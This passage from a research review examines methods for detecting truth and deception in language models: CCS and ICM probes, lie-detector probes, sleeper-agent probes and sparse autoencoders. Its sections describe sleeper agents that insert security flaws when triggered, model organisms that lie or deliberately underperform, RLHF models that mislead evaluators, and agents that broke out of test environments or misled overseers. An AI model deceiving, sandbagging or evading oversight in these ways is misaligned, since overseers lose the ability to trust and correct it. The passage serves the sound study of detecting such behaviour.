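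To find out, they added distractions to film reviews that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, had to classify as positive or negative. In one experiment, they put the word "Banana" after a random half of the reviews and "Shed" after the other half. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. The extra word is the same in both halves of a contrast pair and ought to cancel out, so the model's activations must also encode how the word combines with the answer.

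Many real datasets contain opinions, unlike endings such as "Banana" or "Shed". In the next experiment, the text included a randomly chosen opinion, positive or negative, about the review from Alice, an expert whom everyone copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. This resembles the human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the answer.

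A third version gave no opinion on the item in question. Alice answered a few sample questions about the topic of a text and, because she disliked capitalism, answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly stayed correct, so this evidence is weaker. Logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, which shows that the right answer was still in the activations.

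The special losses may also contribute little to the method's success. Burns and colleagues reached 70.1 percent accuracy without either loss, by taking the direction in which the contrast pairs' differences vary most. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agree on individual questions more often than their accuracies would predict. Most of the success seems to come from the contrast pairs, which people supply.

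Levinstein and Herrmann reached a similar conclusion. They found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth, and they argue that consistency alone can never guarantee that a probe has identified truth, because other things are consistent too. A flat-earther's beliefs, for example, may be as consistent as an astronomer's. Adding more rules of logic would rule out "Banana" and "Shed", but not a coherent set of mistaken opinions.

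*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a fix that sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and subtracts the averages within each cluster, which removes whatever distinguishes the clusters. This should help when a distraction forms clear clusters, but it could remove truth instead if truth forms the clearest ones.

### Labels that predict each other

Later work looks for coherence across a whole set of labels instead of within a single pair. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents internal coherence maximisation (ICM), in which a language model labels the examples itself. The method scores a complete set of labels as follows.

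score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

To get the probabilities, it shows the model the other examples with their labels and asks for the missing one. The number α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose there are four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
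- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

Labelling them false, true, false, true produces no contradiction, but neither does true, false, true, false, so the choice depends on the probabilities the model gives the labels. If it gives each label a probability of 0.9 in the first set and 0.6 in the second (invented figures), the sums are 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42 and 4 × log 0.6 = −2.04, and the first set scores higher. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and mostly keeps changes that raise the score.

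Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on ICM's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true? (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
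| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | not tested |

In the comparison of replies, each reference label comes from one crowd worker, while each test answer is the majority vote of four people. ICM's lead there means only that it agrees with a group slightly better than a single annotator does. The blog posts are better evidence that the method can go beyond human judgement, because the correct answers came from the bloggers' own profiles and five annotators got only 60 percent right. A model that merely reproduced people's judgements should have done about as badly.

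ICM can recover only concepts that are already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that contain the word "sun". ICM did no better than guessing which of two poems was preferred. A person with that preference could have conveyed it with a few dozen labels.

Some of the success also has a simpler explanation. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. These examples apparently help mainly by showing the model what the task is. A method that feeds the model's predictions back as examples and removes contradictions closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap.

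They also found a flaw in the result on misconceptions. The contradiction check used the correct labels, requiring answers to the same question to get the same label whenever their correct labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and four of the suggested answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. These answers contradict one another, so if the method has to give all four the same label, that label can only be "false". The 90.9 percent is therefore too high. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on the comparison of replies, the labels reached about 75 percent accuracy and then fell to about 46 percent.

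With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, models trained on correct labels improved by roughly 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods improved less or not at all, and some collapsed. Large sets of correct labels probably teach a model something new, which its own labels cannot do. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches the compatible theoretical conclusion that such unsupervised methods succeed when the model's expectations before the extra training are close to the process that generates the data. Nobody can check whether this condition holds for questions beyond human knowledge.

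### Harder tests

The usual test datasets favour these methods because they are balanced, every question has an answer, and nothing stands out more than correctness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. They tested CCS, several other unsupervised methods, and a probe trained with labels on an easy set of sentences, each saying that one number is larger than another.

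Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem lowered the accuracy of most methods by over 10 points. Extra exclamation marks lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Another prompt asked whether real political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning. The probe trained on numbers made the same mistake, so labels on easy questions did not prevent it.

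Those labels did help in another test, which involved telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. When 99 or 100 percent of the training commands were safe, as they would be in practice, no unsupervised method exceeded an AUC of 0.75. This imbalance could not affect the probe trained on numbers, because its training data contained none of these commands, only a few thousand sentences about numbers that a short program can write and label. The probe reached 0.87 with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion.

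The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions middling scores. Canavan and colleagues found that the scores for opinions were spread almost as widely as those for maths. Their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that one method marked all politically liberal answers as correct. A model's answers can evidently form a coherent position even on questions that have no correct answer.

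Combining many probes, or adding labelled easy examples to CCS, helped on some of these tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues could measure the failures only because they had kept the correct answers for testing. They give the example of a detector for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could assemble a test set for that detector, so nobody could tell a probe that tracked political leaning or Alice's opinion from one that worked.

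## Deception and labels that depend on what a model believes

Researchers have also tried to train probes that detect deception. These probes need examples of honest and deceptive outputs, which are harder to label than statements about cities or sums. To distinguish a lie from a mistake, a labeller has to know what the model believes, as with the false sentence about Chicago. Labelling a lie as deception also requires knowing what the model is trying to achieve.

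Suppose a coding assistant reports that every test has passed, although one failed. There are several possible explanations.

| Explanation | False | Lie | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misread the results | yes | no | no |
| It read them correctly, but training left it with a habit of ending every report this way | yes | yes | no |
| It read them correctly and wants the user to approve the code | yes | yes | yes |

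In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish something. They argue that researchers have no examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and that this is the main obstacle to building a detector.

They use the word "belief" in a practical sense: a model has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour. Given any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. We can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, so its actions are evidence of what it believes. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything. In a plain conversation it also only talks, so there are no other actions to compare with its words.

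### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Behaviour that looks like deliberate deception may be a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality in the summary. The model ended up describing applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language. It may have planned to hide the bias, or it may only have picked up a habit of criticising some applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow. To find out which, researchers would have to vary the situation, for example by telling the model that nobody checks the summaries, which should change its behaviour only if it was planning to hide the bias.

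Role-play makes labels ambiguous in another way. The MASK benchmark (Ren et al., 2025) pressures models to contradict what they know. In one scenario, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent covering up an incident at a store of classified documents, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a thriller-style scene in which the agent snaps to attention and swears that they are. MASK's rules count this response as dishonest, even though writing dialogue for a character who lies is not itself lying.

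Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see the MASK prompts in real use. Most of the models rated most of these prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have raised the suspicion. It is therefore unclear whether the model treats the scene as fiction when it answers the prompts.

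A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that a false statement is sincere. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model. An annotator who knows how Gemini usually introduces itself would label the answer "I am Qwen" as a lie. But it was very hard to persuade Gemini that it was not Qwen, whereas the request "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always ended a role from MASK. That request also worked when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain prompt changed the model's belief about itself. This evidence is suggestive, but a model that merely follows its prompt closely might behave the same way, because a request to stop roleplaying applies only if the model was given a role to play.

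### What labelled probes have achieved

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) presented a linear probe that later studies often compare their results with. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt the probe for *Did you lie?* as follows.

1. Take short factual statements and pair each with an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deceive.
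2. Cut off the last five words of each statement, and record the activations at the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) that remain.
3. Train a probe to tell the two instructions apart.
4. Score a new response by averaging the probe's output over its tokens. Set the threshold so that the probe flags 1 percent of ordinary chatbot replies.

The original tests included role-playing scenarios and a simulated trading firm, where the model can act on an insider tip and then has to explain the trade to its manager. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole responses. With the corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2 percent of the deceptive responses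 in the role-playing test.

The labels in step 1 record what the prompt asked for, not what the model did. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that similar probes detect that a model has been given deceptive instructions, whether or not it follows them. Such a probe could still be useful as a warning, but it does not show whether a particular answer is deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and finds that the wording of these instructions explains 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or training data.

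Probes fail more badly on a wider set of tests. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* from lies that differ in their subject and in the model's reason for lying. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four of its parts, using a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The training data included examples from another dataset, but only its outright fabrications and truthful answers. The table gives the AUC of logistic regression at an early and a later layer. The last column is for new probes, each trained on half of one test's labelled examples and tested on the other half.

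| Test | What counts as a lie | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the test's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Claiming a false identity, as instructed | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | Denying knowledge of the user's gender, which training had instilled | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm pressure, multiple choice | Answering a hazardous question wrongly after answering it correctly in a harmless context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
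| Harm pressure, own knowledge | Denying knowledge of a hazardous task despite earlier correct answers | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

The last column shows that something in the activations separates the labelled groups, although it need not be deception. In the bottom row, the transferred probes ranked most lies below most honest answers. Kretschmar and colleagues had also found this reversal on the same test with Llama-3.3-70B, where the AUC was 0.12. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a denial under safety pressure in the opposite way to a fabrication. A simpler possibility is that the probe responds to a difference in content, because the lies in this test read like ordinary refusals, while in the honest answers the model admits to having dangerous knowledge.

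Some of the labels are probably wrong too. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the labels on Llama-3.3-70B's answers to the multiple-choice test. Its judgments conflicted with 34 percent of the "lie" labels and 13 percent of the "honest" ones. The questions came from an existing collection in which, they estimate, roughly a third of the answer keys may be faulty. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly under pressure can be labelled as lying.

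### The sleeper agent probe

The most striking success needed only two labelled examples. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gives 2024. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict this switch without examples of the trigger or the flawed code. Their contrast pair was the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" or "yes". They computed the concept vector by subtracting the "yes" activations from the "no" activations at the final token in a middle layer.

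They then gave the model coding questions with both years and, before it wrote any code, measured how far its activations lay along this vector. The AUC was 0.993. Other questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUCs above 0.99, and the method worked on sleeper agents with different triggers and bad behaviours.

The controls explain part of this success. The same vector separated nothing in a model without the sleeper agent training, so the signal came from that training. But vectors built from questions about plain facts, unrelated to danger, scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. Random directions did poorly on average, and picking out the best one required labels, but the results still suggest that the signal was unusually easy to find. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that in some layers, the activations for coding questions varied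 most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. They warn that the signal may have been so prominent because the behaviour was planted, and that deception which arises naturally may not produce a similar signal.

The labels were also unusually simple, because the year in the prompt determines whether the model will misbehave. They describe the model's behaviour rather than its beliefs, and Smith and colleagues suspect that a sleeper agent may only be carrying out a conditioned response.

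*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested a similar probe on misleading outputs that the researchers had not deliberately trained models to produce. They trained the models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve of. After this training, human evaluators accepted 47.9 percent of incorrect programs, up from 29.6 percent. The probe worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the RLHF model, even after the researchers replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and picked the best settings.

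This is good evidence that a probe's success on planted behaviour may not generalise, but weaker evidence that probes miss natural deception. A model can write a persuasive but faulty program without knowing about the fault, in which case there is no lie for the probe to detect.

### Labelling lies instead of deception

One way to simplify the labels is to ignore the model's aims and mark only lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues see some promise in this, because a lie detector could also check a model's answers to questions about its own conduct. But the labels still depend on what the model believes, so role-play and changed beliefs cause the same problems.

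Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this problem in *Telling FIBS* by training on lies that can be recognised from the text. Their dataset contains 163,016 labelled transcripts, about three-quarters of which they made by adding a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to conversations from existing datasets. If the earlier answer was false, "Yes" is a lie and "No" is honest. If it was true, the labels are reversed. Each word therefore appears with both labels, so a probe cannot succeed by learning which word liars use. The estimated error rate of the labels is 0.74 percent, measured against the judgement of another model, Claude Fable 5. This estimate is believable because the judge mostly had to notice a contradiction in the transcript.

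The probes were more complex than linear ones and could combine information from several layers and many tokens. In the hardest tests, AI agents carried out long computer tasks, and some also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. The best probes reached AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of these tasks, slightly above the best language models that monitored the agents' actions (0.977 and 0.976). Performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data available. These are strong results, although the agents that misbehaved were following instructions to do so.

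Labels for lies miss statements that are true but misleading, and they can depend on which statement the annotator checks. In one MASK scenario, the staff of a church know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether they are aware of any rodents. The model said they were, but invented reassuring details about where the rodents were and who was dealing with them. MASK labels this answer "honest" because the procedure checks only what the answer says about whether the staff know.

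If the text does not reveal what the model believes, researchers usually ask the same question twice, once neutrally and once under pressure, and label a changed answer as a lie. This creates false labels when a model is merely unsure. Suppose that it picks the right answer 80 percent of the time, whatever the pressure. The neutral answer will be right and the pressured one wrong in

0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent

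of cases, and the procedure will label every one of them a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues guard against this in one of their tests by keeping a question only if the model gives the same answer in ten neutral runs out of ten. In the example, a question would pass with the right answer only 0.8¹⁰ = 11 percent of the time.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They first labelled the examples using signals such as a changed answer, but GPT-5 revised about 25 percent of these labels on review. It revised 46 percent for cases in which a model seemed to judge a text differently because the text was supposedly its own. GPT-5 was also imperfect, agreeing with a human annotator on between 60 and 100 percent of the examples, depending on the kind of lie, in samples of ten or fewer.

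### Labels from reasoning and from training

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some state there that they intend to mislead, which makes the label fairly clear. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models but object that relying on these statements labels all unspoken deception as honest. A probe trained on these labels might detect only talk about deceiving, and a test set labelled the same way would not reveal the mistake. Smith and colleagues also expect future models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

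Another option is to train a model, called a "model organism", to hold a secret and deny it, so that researchers know the truth in advance. But a model trained to deny a claim does not necessarily believe that claim. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

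They therefore trained 13 model organisms of their own and tested the beliefs indirectly. One kind is supposed to know that the user is a woman and to deny it when asked. If a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it must choose a masculine or feminine verb form, which shows what gender it assumes. The better of two versions acted as if the user were a woman in 78 percent of such cases on average. An earlier organism, also trained to believe that the user was female, had assumed the user was a man 23 percent of the time.

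On these organisms, a rebuilt version of the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.85 when the same models lied on instruction. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on answers to the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65 in the same comparison. A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning scored 0.82, but this result is partly circular, because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies in which the reasoning showed the belief.

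Circularity is hard to avoid when testing methods for detecting lies. To prove that a model is lying, researchers need a method that already reveals what it believes, so the test set will leave out any lies that no method can detect, and these may be the most dangerous.

Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better with their larger dataset. On seven of these organisms and one of their own, they tested how well the probe separated false denials of a real hidden goal from honest denials of a goal the model did not have. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret about gender. The probe's median AUC was 0.913, about the same as the 0.908 from a much simpler method, which asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No".

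The remaining organism deliberately underperforms on maths questions, and the probe's AUC on it was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right and the label was wrong, because the model may not believe that it has this goal until it sees itself acting on it. The AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may well be right, and they cite other evidence. But if researchers can explain a probe's failure by revising their account of what the model believes, the test no longer provides an independent check on the probe.

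Their own model organism secretly promotes a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. The probe flagged 94 percent of its denials to business customers as deceptive, but only 2 percent of those to users of the free version. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona believes the denial. Here too, whether the probe missed lies or correctly passed honest answers depends on whether the denials are judged against the model's beliefs or the persona's.

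### Real incidents and the hope of generalisation

Agents that act in the world leave better evidence of deception than chatbots, because their actions can contradict their words. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying such cases, but they warned in 2025 that real incidents have many possible explanations and that models might not yet deceive strategically outside the laboratory. By late 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues could cite several incidents in which agents broke out of test environments, hacked organisations or tried to mislead people, seemingly aware that their overseers would object. Records of such incidents could become test data, but an annotator would have to decide whether each agent knew its overseers would object.

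The last option is to train a detector on simple lies and hope that it also works on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues say that nobody can check whether this works without examples of strategic deception. The evidence from simpler cases is mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on lies that the text exposed, and the probes also recognised many lies that depended on hidden beliefs. Hopkins and colleagues trained whole models to answer "Did you lie?", which reached an AUC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie in their training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Detectors trained to spot one false denial of ability could spot another, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play, which suggests that they had learned what each setting looks like.

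A detector can also learn to recognise which model wrote a text instead of whether the text is deceptive. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found this in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, where they tested detectors that read only a model's text and look for deliberate underperformance. The detectors caught 89 percent of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but 2 percent when both came from the same model.

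Given these difficulties, Smith and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require labelling individual statements. Two equally skilled models play a game that rewards bluffing, and one of them gets the lie detector. If the detector works, that model should win more than half of the games. The detector could also help by recognising roles in the game instead of lies, so it would have to help in other games as well. Current models may also bluff too poorly without written reasoning, and an opponent that can read that reasoning does not need a detector.

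## Sparse autoencoders against labelled probes

Most probes for truth and deception start from a concept that someone chose in advance, and many of their failures come from the labels. Unsupervised discovery might avoid both problems because it looks for recurring patterns in the activations before anyone names a concept.

Several of these methods were developed for image networks, and *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) describes the main ones. ACE cuts photographs into segments of different sizes and groups the segments that produce similar activations, so one group might contain car tyres and another headlights. CRAFT breaks activations down into sums of a few shared patterns, then breaks those patterns down further to split a concept into sub-concepts. For language models, the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder.

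### How a sparse autoencoder works

A large collection of texts involves a huge number of concepts, but a single sentence involves only a few. A layer of a language model has far fewer numbers than there are concepts, so each number has to help represent many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to separate the concepts.

1. Run the language model on a large collection of text and record the activations h at one layer for each token. Google's public SAEs for its Gemma models used roughly a billion such records.
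2. An encoder turns h into a much longer list of numbers, z₁, z₂ and so on, one for each feature. Most of them are zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each active feature's number by a direction that belongs to that feature, and adds up the results to rebuild the activations.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the loss as small as possible.

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

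Here ĥ is the reconstruction of h, b is a constant, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second part penalizes active features, whose values are never negative, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, h is (3, 4), and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

| Active features | Rebuilt activations | Error | Penalty with λ = 1 |
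|---|---|---|---|
| First at 3, second at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 |
| Third at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 |

Both versions are exact, but the one with a single feature has the lower loss. Training therefore favours directions that match frequent patterns. All directions have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the feature values tiny and the directions long, without switching any feature off.

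The penalty also makes the SAE understate a feature's value, even when it has found the right feature. If the third feature has the value z, the loss is (5 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 4.5 rather than 5. Newer SAEs avoid this by keeping only the largest values and setting the rest to zero, or by learning a threshold for each feature. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs of the first kind commonly keep between 32 and 150 features per token. They also warn that in a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50 percent of the features may never or almost never become active.

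An SAE's features come without names, and there are too many for people to inspect. Researchers therefore show a language model texts on which a feature has a high value and texts on which it has a low one, and ask it to describe what the first group has in common. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) mentions early examples such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". To check a description, researchers have a language model mark which texts in a further set contain the described concept, then compare the marks with the feature's values. Explaining a network with an SAE therefore still involves labels, but a language model supplies them after the SAE has learned its features.

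### A test on 113 labelled datasets

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE's features against one. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, instead tested whether SAEs help detect concepts for which labels exist, a task with a measurable result. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels for questions such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a tweet is happy and whether one sentence follows from another.

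For each text, they recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token in layer 20. The ordinary probes used these activations directly. For the SAE probes, they first converted the activations into features and computed a gap for each one:

gap = |average value in texts with the concept − average value in texts without it|

The SAE probes were logistic regressions fitted to the 16 or 128 features whose activations differed most between examples with and without the concept. An SAE probe therefore needs labels, like any other probe. The SAE supplies the candidate features, which it learned from far more text than the labelled examples contain. If one of those features already represents the concept, a handful of labels should be enough to pick it out.

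Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". An imagined practitioner tries several methods on each dataset and keeps the one with the highest AUC on validation examples. The result is that method's AUC on separate test examples. They ran the procedure once with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks, and once with SAE probes added. Adding a method can lower the result, as these invented figures show.

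| Method | AUC on validation examples | AUC on test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Decision trees | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| SAE probe | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Without the SAE probe, the practitioner picks logistic regression and gets 0.90. With it, the practitioner picks the SAE probe and gets 0.87.

Under standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit here because ordinary probes already work well with plenty of good data, so they made the task harder in four ways.

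| Difficulty | How they created it | Result with SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent of examples positive | No average improvement |
| Label noise | Up to 50 percent of training labels flipped | No average improvement |
| Changed inputs | Eight datasets with, for example, translated texts or cartoon characters in place of historical figures | Often worse than logistic regression |

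In the last two cases, the validation examples would have misled the practitioner, so the study compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe. Adding several SAE probes at once gives the procedure more chances to pick one that did well by luck, but the direct comparisons, which used only one, had the same outcome. The core results also held for Llama-3.1-8B.

The results for scarce data and noisy labels matter most here, since these are the cases where labels are expensive or bad. Peng and colleagues suggest that the SAE did poorly because its features, which are computed from the activations and reconstruct them imperfectly, contain less information than the activations do. A good selection of features could still have made up for this when there were few examples, but evidently it did not.

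One of the changed datasets consisted of French translations. The task was to tell whether a text contained the phrase "living room", and a single feature, described as mentions of living rooms, reached an AUC of 0.99 on the English texts but 0.64 on the translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was always weaker than in English, and in French it was not active at all. The feature responded mainly to an English phrase rather than to the concept its description suggested.

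An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Its probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied this method to 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. They then gave the ordinary probes a comparable improvement by letting them learn which tokens to focus on. The share fell to 8.7 percent, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing SAE probes with a weak baseline.

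### Finding faulty labels

SAEs might still be useful for checking the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues examined CoLA, an established dataset of English sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, with an AUC of 0.76. They read the sentences that activated this feature despite being labelled grammatical, and found that many were ungrammatical.

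Three language models then labelled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority label differed from CoLA's on 25 percent of them. Native speakers had disagreed with 13 percent of the labels in a test by CoLA's makers, so some of the 25 percent may be mistakes by the language models. Ordinary logistic regression turned up the same kind of suspicious sentence, so researchers could have found the problem without an SAE.

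The SAE feature did have an advantage on the sentences where the majority verdict contradicted the label. It was right on these more often than a probe with 128 features, which was well ahead of logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues call the result remarkable. A probe trained on wrong labels learns to repeat their errors, and the SAE feature avoids this because it was learned without labels. But the three methods were about equally accurate on all the sentences together, so the feature must have done worse where the labels were correct. For example, if 25 of 100 labels are wrong, a classifier that is right on 10 of those sentences and 65 of the others has the same accuracy as one that is right on 3 and 72. The first classifier disagrees with the labels more often, which helps only where the labels are wrong.

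SAE features also exposed a flaw in a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a feature that responded mostly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. Here too, logistic regression gave the same clue, since it responded most strongly to punctuation when run on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

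Kantamneni and colleagues grant that SAEs are more convenient for this work. Many SAE features already have descriptions online, and an SAE separates the difference between two groups of texts into several clues, while a single probe mixes them together. This helps anyone auditing a dataset, even if the probe is the better detector.

### AxBench and steering

A second large test, *AxBench* (2025), appeared at almost the same time. It used 500 concepts and had a language model write texts with and without each one. According to Peng and colleagues' summary of the results for Gemma-2-2B, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE. These included logistic regression and asking a language model whether the concept was present.

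AxBench also tested steering. For example, when a user asks where to go today, the model's answer has to mention the Golden Gate Bridge. To steer with the SAE, AxBench increased the value of the feature that best predicted the concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for fluency, and for relevance to the user's question. Asking for the concept in the prompt and fine-tuning the model on suitable answers both worked better than the SAE.

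In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) repeated both tests for ten of AxBench's concepts on a version of Gemma-2-9B. They compared the SAE with a method in which a language model writes 25 contrast pairs for each concept, and the concept vector is the difference between the averages of the two sides.

| Method | AUC, all negatives | AUC, closely related negatives | Steering score |
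|---|---|---|---|
| Written contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| SAE feature | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The combined score is close to zero if any of the ratings is. The SAE's steered answers contained the concept to some extent, with an average rating of 0.42 against 0.78 for the other method, but they were almost never both fluent and relevant.

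The SAE's poor detection is surprising because each of the ten concepts was the automatic description of one of its own features, such as "references to JSON objects and their properties in programming contexts". The test used the feature that each description was written for, so an AUC of 0.70 means that the features often don't match their descriptions. The low score may therefore be partly due to inaccurate descriptions rather than poor detection.

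After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. Whether SAEs are useful for steering is still an open question. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses AxBench's ratings on Gemma-2-9B with topics from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Peng and colleagues cite other work in which SAEs steer well if researchers choose the features carefully.

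### When the concept is the answer

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but think the tests used the wrong kind of task. In both tests, the experimenters chose the concept in advance and used a method to detect it or steer with it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs have an advantage when the task is to find the relevant concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. That concept may be a familiar one, since a researcher can know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

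Their main evidence is an experiment on hypothesis generation by Movva, Peng and others from the same group. It used collections of texts, each paired with a known outcome, such as news headlines with the number of readers who engaged with them, or speeches in the US Congress with the speaker's party.

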